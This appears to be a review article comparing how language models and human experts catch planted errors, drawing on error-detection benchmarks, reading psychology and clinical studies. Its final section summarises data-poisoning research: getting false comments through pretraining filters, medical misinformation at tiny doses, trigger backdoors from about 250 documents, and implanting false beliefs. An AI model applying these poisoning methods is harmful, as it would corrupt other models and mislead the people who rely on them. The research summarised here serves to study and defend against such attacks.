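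GPT-4o had the best overall score when He et al. ran it in May 2025. Its F1 score was 52% on general errors, 47% on domain errors and 38% on reasoning errors. He et al. take the lower reasoning score as evidence that models struggle with financial reasoning, but GPT-4o found 57% of the reasoning errors and only 52% of the domain errors. Its F1 score was lower on reasoning because 72% of its reasoning flags were wrong.

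Two finance students who checked 100 of the documents found fewer errors than GPT-4o but had higher precision. Their recall was between 44% and 61%, and their precision was about 84% at every level. The comparison probably favors GPT-4o somewhat, because it also wrote the planted errors and helped filter them. But the scoring was strict, since a model got no credit for finding the right sentence if it named the wrong type of error.

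Detection rates vary far more across the 15 error types than across the three levels. GPT-4o found about 90% of impossible dates and wrong units of measurement but only 22% of calculation errors. In one calculation error, a report gives the annual demand for artificial hip joints as 285,995, while its figures for the three kinds add up to 276,609. Each number is believable, so only a reader who adds up the three figures will notice. GPT-4o found none of the ambiguous expressions. In one of these, "except in special circumstances" was added to a rule against imposing unreasonable conditions on a winning bidder. The phrase weakens the rule, but it reads like ordinary contract language, and some readers might not call it an error.

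Some omissions were easier to spot than others. GPT-4o found 74% of missing numbers, which leave a gap in the sentence, as when a plot of land has an area of "square meters". It found 49% of omitted financial details, such as the weekly change that should follow a price. The sentence is still complete and true without that detail, so the reviewer has to know what such a report normally includes to notice the omission. Litvak's uncaught omissions are similar.

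The amount of checking an error requires seems to be a better predictor of how hard it is to find than the amount of text changed. An impossible date and a flipped sign in an equation each change only a character or two, but the date breaks a rule that every model has learned, while checking the sign may take a page of algebra.

The effect of distance is harder to isolate. On FinED-Bench, the best F1 scores fell from nearly 60% on short research reports to between 10% and 17% on company bylaws and prospectuses of more than 32,000 words, but several of the models had context windows of only 32,768 tokens, too small for many of these documents. The position of the error also had some effect. Qwen3-14B scored 23% on errors in the first third of a document, 13% in the middle and 21% at the end, much as earlier work on long texts would predict.

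Most of these tests exclude the falsehoods that should be hardest to catch. Xi and colleagues required errors to be visible from the paper alone, and He and colleagues deleted any that a reader couldn't infer from the context. Nguyen and colleagues dropped changes to values that the rest of the paper never uses. Lovering and colleagues planted only internal contradictions. A discharge haemoglobin of 9.4 instead of 8.9 would therefore not have qualified for any of the four tests. Claims that only a cited work can refute pose a similar problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that every system but one missed more than 70% of planted citation errors in astrophysics papers, although GPT-5.5 found 81% of errors of all kinds in machine-learning papers. Changes to isolated facts therefore probably escape detection more often than the headline scores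 suggest.

### Comparing scores between tests

GPT-5's recall varied widely with the design of the test. It found 39% of the errors in FLAWS, 50% on a small English version of FinED-Bench, 64% of the inconsistencies in long reports, and, in court opinions, 56% of the wrong pages and nearly all the unrelated cases. A ranking that took each model's score from a different test would therefore mostly reflect differences between the tests.

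The tests differ in ways that directly affect recall. FLAWS limits a model to ten passages, whereas Litvak let GPT-5.5 make about 50 comments per paper. Verma points the model to the citation and supplies the source, while Lovering and colleagues have it search text as long as a short book. Even similar scores may match by coincidence. Litvak notes that Nguyen and colleagues' best result, 71.6%, is close to his own score of 71. But he had revised his errors until they were hard enough for the models of the time, and his score would have been different if he had stopped revising at a different point.

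For the same reason, the rise from 39% on FLAWS in 2025 to 71.6% in 2026 doesn't measure progress. The model improved, but the errors also changed. The 2025 errors were ones a model had searched for and missed, while the 2026 errors had only passed a validity check. OpenAIReview's more thorough reading also added about 12 points.

Kensho's test is the best measure of progress here because it was repeated with the same documents and errors. Kensho reports that GPT-5 found 64% of the errors and GPT-5.5 found 76%, a third fewer misses. Among the smaller models, GPT-5 mini found 51% and GPT-5.4 mini found 67%. Some of the improvement could come from later models having seen the published test in training, but a gain this large across most document types is probably mostly real.

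Newer models don't always find more errors. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5, and in Litvak's test Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors while Opus 4.6 found 59. Opus 4.8 also made about a quarter fewer comments, so it may be more selective. Without a count of false alarms, we can't tell whether that was an improvement.

The most recent runs in the table below date from June 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The MExAS results from November suggest that those models would find more errors, but nobody appears to have run them on these tests.

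| Test | Planted errors | System and date | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | One in each of 713 altered machine-learning papers | GPT-5, 2025 | 39.1% with ten passages | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four kinds, in 24 papers from eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, 2026 | 71.6% | Not measured |
| Litvak | 100 in ten psychology papers | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | 71% | Not measured |
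| Litvak | The same 100 | All systems pooled, March to June 2026 | 93% | Not measured |
| Lovering and colleagues | One in each of 375 long documents | GPT-5, 2025 | 64% | About half of sampled flags wrong or doubtful |
| Kensho | The same 375 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | 76% | Not reported |
| Verma | Unrelated cases in court opinions | GPT-5.4 with reasoning, 2026 | 99.8% | 13.1% of sound citations |
| Verma | Wrong pages in court opinions | GPT-5.4 with reasoning, 2026 | 59.8% | 13.1% of sound citations |
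| He and colleagues | 4,123 in 973 Chinese financial documents | GPT-4o, May 2025 | 67% | 62% of flags |

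## Why human reviewers miss planted errors

People miss planted errors too, even when they are looking for mistakes. The two doctors who took the MEDEC test gave the wrong answer about the faulty sentence on a third of the texts, and the finance students who checked Chinese documents found only about half of the errors. This is partly because of how people normally read, which psychologists were studying long before language models existed.

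### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although most of them know that it was Noah who took the animals. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They told participants that some questions might be distorted, but people who had the relevant knowledge still answered as if nothing were wrong 52% of the time.

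Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. For each question, the students could choose the answer that would fit the undistorted question, a wrong answer, "can't say" or "don't know". The researchers told them that some questions might be unanswerable and that "can't say" was then correct. On the distorted questions, the students chose the answer that would fit the undistorted version 49% of the time and "can't say" 39% of the time. They also chose "can't say" for 11% of the sound questions. If "can't say" counts as flagging an error, their recall was 39% and their false-positive rate was 11%.

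Missing knowledge explains very little of this. In a second experiment, 200 people answered similar questions online and then had to supply each correct name, such as the biblical figure who took two of each animal onto the Ark. They gave the right name 73% of the time. When Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only the questions where a participant had done so, the share of Moses-type answers fell from 54% to 52%.

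The illusion also isn't mainly due to a lack of motivation. In a third experiment, with 315 students, some received 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. The unpaid students fell for an average of 9.6 of the 20 distorted questions, and those offered 30 cents fell for 8.1. A possible bonus of €12 is small compared with a patient's safety, so people might read more carefully when more depends on it. But the experiment gives little reason to think a hospital could solve the problem by telling its doctors to concentrate.

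Both humans and models are more likely to miss a planted falsehood when it is close to the truth. Erickson and Mattson found that the illusion disappeared when the question was about Nixon. Later researchers found that the illusion grows stronger the closer the false name is to the true one in meaning or sound. In ClashEval, GPT-4o similarly accepted a believable false drug dose but rejected a wildly high one.

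### Reading for the gist

People seem to miss the wrong name, rather than notice it, assume it is a slip, and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this, as Speckmann and Unkelbach describe, by giving two groups different instructions. One group had to take every question literally, so the right response to the Moses question was "can't say". The other had to ignore small mistakes and answer "two". If people normally noticed the wrong name and then overlooked it, the second group's task should have been harder, because overlooking it is an extra step. Instead, it was easier, judging by both errors and response times. The literal group fell for about a third of the distorted questions.

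This test assumes that people remember and follow the instruction to read literally, which they may not. Speckmann and Unkelbach's own design provides stronger evidence against the politeness explanation, because the correct response was on the screen for every question.

Reder and Cleeremans proposed a different explanation, called partial matching, in which a reader compares a sentence with memory only until enough of it fits. The animals, the pairs and the Ark all fit the story of the flood, and Moses, another leader from the Old Testament, fits well enough. Reading this way saves effort and rarely causes trouble, since most sentences people read are roughly true. But it would also lead a reader to miss the advice to drink cold milk, because the line is in the right place in the discharge note, it concerns the right part of the body, and a doctor might well recommend a soothing drink.

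People do better when something directs them to the doubtful word. Erickson and Mattson turned the question into a statement that began with "Moses" and asked whether it was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. They changed both the position of the name and the task, so we can't tell which change helped more. The result resembles what happens when a prompt asks a model to look for errors rather than give a general review. Expertise in the subject and text that is harder to process also weaken the illusion.

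### Contradictions far apart

The Moses question conflicts with something the reader already knows, whereas to notice a contradiction within a document, the reader has to remember the first statement on reaching the second. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* cites psychological studies from 1992 and 1993 as finding that people are poor at noticing contradictions in unfamiliar, informative text, especially when the two statements are far apart.

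Reading for the gist would lead reviewers to miss planted errors. Someone who reads that a patient takes omeprazole, 40 mg twice daily, will probably remember the drug for much longer than the dose. If the next line gives the dose as 20 mg once daily, the conflict is easy to see. If the second dose appears two hundred pages later, the reader may remember only that the patient was on omeprazole, which is consistent with both doses.

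### Rare errors

Reviewers may also miss a planted error because most lines in most documents are sound. The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which used an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

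People might miss rare targets because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they now want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the reviewer's recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, and let $z$ convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

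$d'$ measures how well the reviewer can tell errors from sound items, and $c$ measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an item. If a reviewer has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0, they catch 84% of the errors and wrongly flag 16% of the sound items. If $c$ rises to 1, they catch 50% of the errors and wrongly flag 2% of the sound items, although their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed.

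In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold $c$ was about 1.8 standard deviations higher than when targets were common, but $d'$ did not change reliably. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because the small studies reported the largest effects, which is a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, though, and professional radiologists and security officers showed the same pattern as novices.

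A higher threshold makes sense for a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents contain an error. With $c$ at 0, the reviewer above would miss one or two of them and raise about 157 false alarms. With $c$ at 1, the same reviewer would miss five and raise only 23 false alarms. The higher threshold leads to far fewer mistakes in total, but it is still the worse choice for a hospital, where a missed error can injure someone.

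People searching for rare targets may also stop looking too soon or stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned after each trial whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if the bursts lowered people's threshold for reporting a target without making them better at telling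 targets from non-targets. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar result in the MExAS test after it told its helper models to expect far more errors than there were.

### From images to text

The prevalence effect appears when people examine X-rays, look for a letter T among Ls, watch for hazards on the road or decide whether two photographs show the same face. But nobody in this research asked people to find a false statement in prose, and a reader can't recognise a false recommendation by its shape, as they can a T. Applying the effect to documents therefore takes some guesswork.

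The lack of feedback in hospitals is a bigger difficulty. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and in the road and face experiments the effect appeared only with such feedback. A doctor who signs a discharge note usually doesn't learn that one of its lines was false, so the effect may be weaker in a hospital than in a laboratory.

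The effect of rarity could even be reversed. Levari and colleagues had people sort items into two categories without feedback and gradually made one category rarer. People began to include borderline cases in that category. In one experiment, which used text, participants who saw fewer and fewer unethical research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones they would previously have accepted. By analogy, a reviewer who meets few real errors might start flagging trivial problems.

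Expectations probably affect document reviewers too, because feedback seems to work by teaching people how rare the targets are. Someone who has been told that a set of notes is reliable, or has found that it is, is likely to want more evidence before objecting to a line.

### Manuscripts with deliberate errors

Peer review, in which a journal asks experts to assess a paper before publication, gives a more direct test. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and the 221 who returned a report mentioned an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

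In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers during the study. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors of method. Training had only a slight effect, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

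The reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that isn't truly random. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw is more likely to recommend rejection. Some may then have stopped looking, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper.

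Both trials counted what reviewers wrote, so their results don't distinguish errors that reviewers overlooked from errors they noticed but left out. Reports are short, and an expert with three strong objections may not bother to add a fourth. Reviewers may also have missed errors because the journal asked for a general opinion on the paper. They might find more if asked only to check the claims, as GPT-4 did with the false proof, but neither trial tested this.

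These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 71% on psychology papers, because the errors were different and the model made far more comments per paper than a human reviewer normally would. Even so, the BMJ results are reason to doubt that expert review dependably catches planted errors, since the reviewers missed more than two thirds of the major ones.

### Fourteen problems in an intensive-care chart

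Doctors face a harder search when the document is a whole patient chart. A patient in intensive care generates more than 1,400 items of data a day, not counting notes and drug orders. For *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (2014), Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University built two charts for invented patients in the hospital's electronic record system. Each chart contained 14 safety issues, such as an antibiotic dose that was wrong for the patient's kidneys. The 116 participants ranged from first-year doctors to fellows, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. They had ten minutes to read a chart and then presented the case to a member of the research team, who counted the issues they had recognised.

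On their first attempt, participants recognised 39% of the issues, or between five and six of the 14. Interns averaged 30%, residents 42% and fellows 49%, so experience helped, but even the fellows missed about half. Participants recognised most of the individual issues between 20% and 80% of the time, so few were obvious to everyone or missed by everyone.

Many of these issues were accurate data that called for action, such as a fall in blood pressure, rather than false statements. A doctor who overlooks a dangerous trend might still catch a false recommendation. But both tasks require the doctor to reach the relevant line, compare it with other information and see that it is wrong for this patient.

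After the exercise, an instructor went through the chart with each participant and showed them what they had missed and where to find it. Twenty-five participants took the test again with the other chart, most of them more than a month later. Their average rose from about 40% to about 63%. Three kinds of problem appeared in both charts, so Stephenson and colleagues could also compare first and repeat attempts on each kind.

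| Problem | Recognised on a first attempt | Recognised on a repeat attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic dose wrong for the patient's kidney function | 21% | 48% |
| Important change in blood pressure or circulation over more than a day | 53% | 78% |
| Patient too heavily sedated | 22% | 47% |

To see that the antibiotic dose is wrong, a doctor has to connect the drug record with laboratory results on another screen. First-time participants usually failed this check across distant parts of a document. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because they did just as badly on sedation, which nurses record as a score on a scale.

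The improvement is large compared with the effect of training in the BMJ trial. Stephenson and colleagues credit the exercise rather than the extra months at work, because people on their second attempt did better than even the fellows on their first. That is reasonable, but no group repeated the test without the instructor's feedback, which had taught participants what kinds of problems the researchers tended to include. This knowledge is useful in a hospital if real errors fall into the same categories, but someone planting a falsehood could choose a different kind.

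Reviewers missed some errors because they never saw them. *The Impact of Electronic Health Record–Based Simulation During Intern Boot Camp* (Miller, Scholl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Oregon group had tracked doctors' eye movements and screen use in earlier simulations. The doctors had no standard route through a chart, and there were very few screens that all of them opened. The group linked this variation to missed safety issues. A doctor who doesn't open the drug record can't notice a wrong dose in it. The AI agents that never opened most of the documents in a collection had the same problem.

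Miller and colleagues then gave interns about an hour of training on which screens to consult. Afterwards, 73% of the interns opened all ten of the most used screens, compared with 45% of residents who had worked on the same or similar charts without the training. The researchers did not measure whether the interns found more errors, and opening the right screen is only the first of the five steps in catching an error.

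### Drafts written by AI

Doctors increasingly have to check drafts written by language models. In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-generated reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained an error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four.

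Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. Only five physicians caught that error. The reply was plausible because most children who vomit do have a stomach bug, so physicians had to notice that it left out a more serious possibility.

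Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people per reply) sent the faulty replies without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each faulty reply and still left the error in. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* shows how this can happen. The clinicians it covers corrected names, doses and details of tests, but they also turned paragraphs into lists, moved text under other headings and cut repetition.

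*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial from October 2026 that shows in more detail which errors doctors catch. The researchers assigned 153 children in a paediatric emergency department to have their discharge documents prepared either from the usual templates or from a draft by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The errors in these drafts were the model's own, not planted.

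Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. The model had added 22 statements that the chart did not support, and doctors removed 18 of them (82%). It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors corrected only 6 (27%). The exact percentages are unreliable because the numbers are so small, particularly if a few doctors or a few abbreviations account for many of the errors, but the gap is too wide to dismiss as chance.

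A likely reason is that the doctor had just treated the child. An invented symptom or instruction conflicts with a fresh memory of the patient, so the doctor can do a source check without opening the chart. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is more like Moses on the Ark. "MS", for example, can stand for either mitral stenosis or multiple sclerosis. Even a doctor who knows which one the patient has may read past the wrong one, because it is a familiar phrase in the right place. The summary doesn't list the abbreviations, so this explanation is a guess.

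The trial's reviewers found no serious discrepancies in the final records, and families understood the two kinds of document equally well. Some doctors may therefore have seen a wrong expansion and decided it wasn't worth correcting. That would be less reassuring in a record that other doctors will rely on for years.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. Speech software often produces words that sound right but make no sense in the sentence. Such errors are easier to notice than plausible ones, just as readers notice Nixon in place of Noah more readily than Moses. The review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard for people to spot, as they are for models.

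### Is it automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking because a machine produced it. Automation complacency is the related tendency to monitor a system less closely the more reliable it has been. Biro and colleagues suggest that complacency may explain their results. Most of the drafts were fine, so the physicians may have become less watchful. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

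Biro's study can't show whether AI contributed to the missed errors. A person who reads 14 good replies and four bad ones might also become less careful if a colleague had written all 18, which is roughly what the prevalence effect would predict. People miss errors at similar rates where no AI is involved. The BMJ reviewers missed 67% to 75% of the planted problems in manuscripts by human authors, and the Oregon doctors missed about 60% of the issues in a chart, compared with 67% for Biro's physicians. These tasks are too different for the similar rates to prove much, but they do show that experts can miss most errors even when no AI is involved.

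The paediatric trial is also evidence against simple deference to the software, since doctors deleted 18 of the 22 unsupported additions it made. If there was automation bias in the trial, it affected some kinds of error much more than others.

To isolate the bias, an experimenter would give the same messages and the same faulty draft replies to two randomly chosen groups of physicians, telling one group that an AI wrote the drafts and the other that a colleague did. Any difference in misses would come from the label. A third group would answer the patients without a draft. If many of them also failed to suspect ketoacidosis, the draft would not be responsible for those misses, because physicians would make the same mistake without it. The experimenter would also have to vary how many of the drafts were faulty, to separate trust in the machine from the expectation that errors are rare.

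*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in 2025 that had part of this design. Seventeen eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Some edited AI drafts, the rest wrote from scratch with matching templates, and the unedited drafts served as a third set. This comparison can show whether starting from a draft leads to better or worse documents overall, but it doesn't settle the question of bias, because the doctors who edited had the model's errors to find while the others had only their own. The drafts also didn't clearly save time on discharge summaries. The estimated saving was one minute, but the uncertainty ranged from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost.

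Fluent writing may explain the missed errors better than machine authorship does. The Moses illusion is weaker when text is harder to process, and language models write very smooth prose. A doctor might therefore read an AI draft less critically than a colleague's hurried notes, even without knowing which was which. The experiment with two labels would not detect this, since both groups would read the same polished text. Testing it would require a second comparison, with the same errors in rougher writing.

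### What people and models each miss

Human and model reviewers both accept a falsehood more readily when it is close to the truth, have trouble with omissions, and find fewer errors when the request doesn't direct them to a specific claim. Someone who plants a falsehood with these weaknesses in mind has a fair chance of getting it past either.

Human reviewers and models differ more in their strengths. The emergency doctors could reject invented details because they had met the patient, which a model can't do unless someone supplies the chart. A model can read all of a long report at any hour, and does very well on errors that break a fixed rule, such as impossible dates. On the Chinese financial documents, the students found fewer errors than GPT-4o, but a much larger share of their flags were correct.

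Whether using both helps depends on how far their misses overlap. If a person finds a share $h$ of the errors and a model finds a share $m$, together they find

$$\max(h, m) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min(1,\, h + m)$$

Suppose the person finds half of the planted errors and the model finds two thirds. Together they find two thirds if the model catches everything the person does, 83% if their misses are independent, and all of them if they never miss the same error. None of the studies described here reports how many errors people and models both missed, so the true figure could be anywhere from two thirds to 100%.

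Some anecdotal evidence suggests that people and models miss partly different errors. In the drafts of the Kensho paper, a model caught the wrong computing time, while the researchers caught a misordered table that several models had missed. By contrast, in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, two people searching together for rare targets did no better than one, perhaps because both expected to find nothing.

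It probably also matters whether reviewers see a model's flags before or after they read the document. Flags give reviewers specific claims to check, and people are better at judging a single doubtful claim than at noticing one while reading. Reviewers can also discard many of the model's false alarms, as long as they check each flag against the source and don't rely on the model's explanation, which may be invented. But reviewers who see the flags first may pay less attention to the unflagged lines, which contain every error the model missed. Reading the document before seeing the flags would avoid this, though it wouldn't save any time.

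## False statements planted in training data and reference collections

In the tests described so far, reviewers received a document and a task, sometimes only to summarize it. Language models also take in a lot of text that nobody asks them to judge. Developers train them on billions of web pages, and retrieval systems search a document collection and add a few passages to the prompt. Neither process normally includes checking whether the text is true.

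Data poisoning means placing false or harmful text in the material that a model learns from or retrieves. Suppose a web page about diseases of the gullet is accurate except for one sentence, "Cold milk soothes bleeding oesophagitis." In training, the model learns from this sentence along with everything else the corpus contains on the subject, whereas a retrieval system may give the model the sentence word for word.

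### From a web page to a training set

A training set usually starts with a crawl, in which a program downloads web pages. Other software extracts the text, and filters then discard most of it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text in public comments would get through. They planted comments in stored copies of real pages, so nothing false went onto the live web, and ran the copies through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training set.

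| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has public comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters keep the page | 28.8% |
| Language filters keep the page | 40.4% |
| The quality filter keeps the page | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But the comparison assumes that someone plants text on every page with comments and that no website blocks it. It also depends on one set of filters, and commercial developers may use different ones.

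The filters discarded most of the pages, but largely for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Developers may also have a language model rewrite web text before training. About two thirds of the planted claims remained after this rewriting.

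### Why a quality filter misses the sentence

A quality filter gives each document a single score. Developers typically train it on a stand-in for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. The one in Dolma 3 is a fastText classifier, which roughly speaking averages the lists of numbers that represent the words on the page:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

On a page of 1,000 words, the five words of the milk sentence contribute 0.5% of the average, and they are ordinary words for a page about the gullet. The score would be practically the same if the sentence said that cold milk does *not* soothe bleeding oesophagitis. Raising the pass mark wouldn't help, because the rest of the page is well written and accurate.

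Graf and colleagues suggest considering provenance, for instance by filtering comments separately from the main text. This could stop a false comment, but not a false sentence in the article itself. Screening for harmful content has limits too. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Medical misinformation at one part in 100,000

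The best-known experiment on false medical claims in training data is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in The Pile, a widely used training set, with these articles. Models trained on the altered versions produced more misinformation on those topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

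The team then reduced the share of training data they replaced to look for a safe level. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions still rose by 4.8% with only 0.001% of the data replaced. TechSpot instead reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level. TechSpot's figure may be the total rate and the 4.8% the increase, but this is unclear from the two accounts.

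The evidence for the lowest dose is fairly weak. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. He also notes the team used only one training set. It is safer to conclude that small doses of misinformation can do harm than to treat 0.001% as a known threshold.

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. A benchmark can reveal a false belief only if it includes questions about it, and even then the overall score may barely change. If a planted claim affects two questions in a test of 1,000, it can lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points, which would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs.

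*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found the same with a better control. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B was trained on false capital cities and another on the true ones, with everything else matched. On a general test of 14,042 questions, the falsely trained copy scored 4.4 points below the original model but only 0.3 below the truthfully trained copy. Almost all of the drop came from the additional training, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect the capitals.

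### Planting a trigger and planting a belief

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of documents needed to poison a model hardly depends on its size. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed an unusual phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but none did so reliably with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

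This behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off is its trigger. Adding clean text probably does little to prevent a backdoor, because such text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model rarely sees normal text following it. Clean data can even help a backdoor form. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create one when mixed with similar clean examples.

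The milk sentence has no trigger, so it has to compete with accurate pages about oesophagitis, and a larger training set contains more of them. The near-constant count may therefore not apply to false beliefs, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. Anthropic also cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Alber and colleagues assumed that the amount of poisoned text has to grow with the training set. By their estimate, which TechSpot quotes, poisoning a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles.

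In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that all supported one false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before it answered as if the claim were true. It needed more for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. These numbers can't be compared directly with the 250 documents used to plant a trigger, because fine-tuning a finished model differs too much from training one from scratch, but they suggest that planting a belief takes more documents than planting a trigger.

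The consistency of false statements seems to matter as well as their number. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they followed a consistent false rule. Another false rule left a weak preference for the truth, so consistency can't be the whole explanation. The models were also tiny and the data artificial. Still, a single false sentence would probably have little effect, whereas a model could learn a falsehood repeated consistently across thousands of documents much as it learns a fact.

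A model that has learned a falsehood may no longer be able to detect it. When Slocum and colleagues asked their models to criticise a text containing the planted claim, the models usually failed to identify the claim as false unless it was very implausible. A model that had learned that cold milk soothes a bleeding gullet would probably accept the milk line in the discharge note, because it would check the line against the same falsehood.

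Later training may weaken the effect, but the evidence conflicts. TechSpot reports that neither instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, nor changes to the prompt repaired Alber and colleagues' models. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning. The smallest model kept much more of the effect. A mild brand preference may be easier to remove than a medical claim, and we can infer little from either result about the far larger models of late 2026.

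### When the direct question gives the wrong impression

Tian and Rizoiu found that a model's answers to direct questions about a planted false fact are a poor guide to what the model will do with that fact. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each altered fact. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time.

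The models then played a game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities, and chose the city that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games, which was 2 to 14 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. The game's design partly explains the low rate, since the program can correct for one wrong answer. But on questions that separated the false capital from the true one, the smallest model favoured the false capital only 42% of the time, so it used the false fact inconsistently.

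The opposite error is more worrying. Tian and Rizoiu retrained poisoned models on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer on at least 96% of direct comparisons. A developer who tested the repair with direct questions would have declared these models fixed, but in the game they led the program to the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that received the same retraining but were never poisoned did so 88.4% of the time. These results come from only three runs, and most of the ability survived when the original training had added the false statements alongside true ones instead of replacing them.

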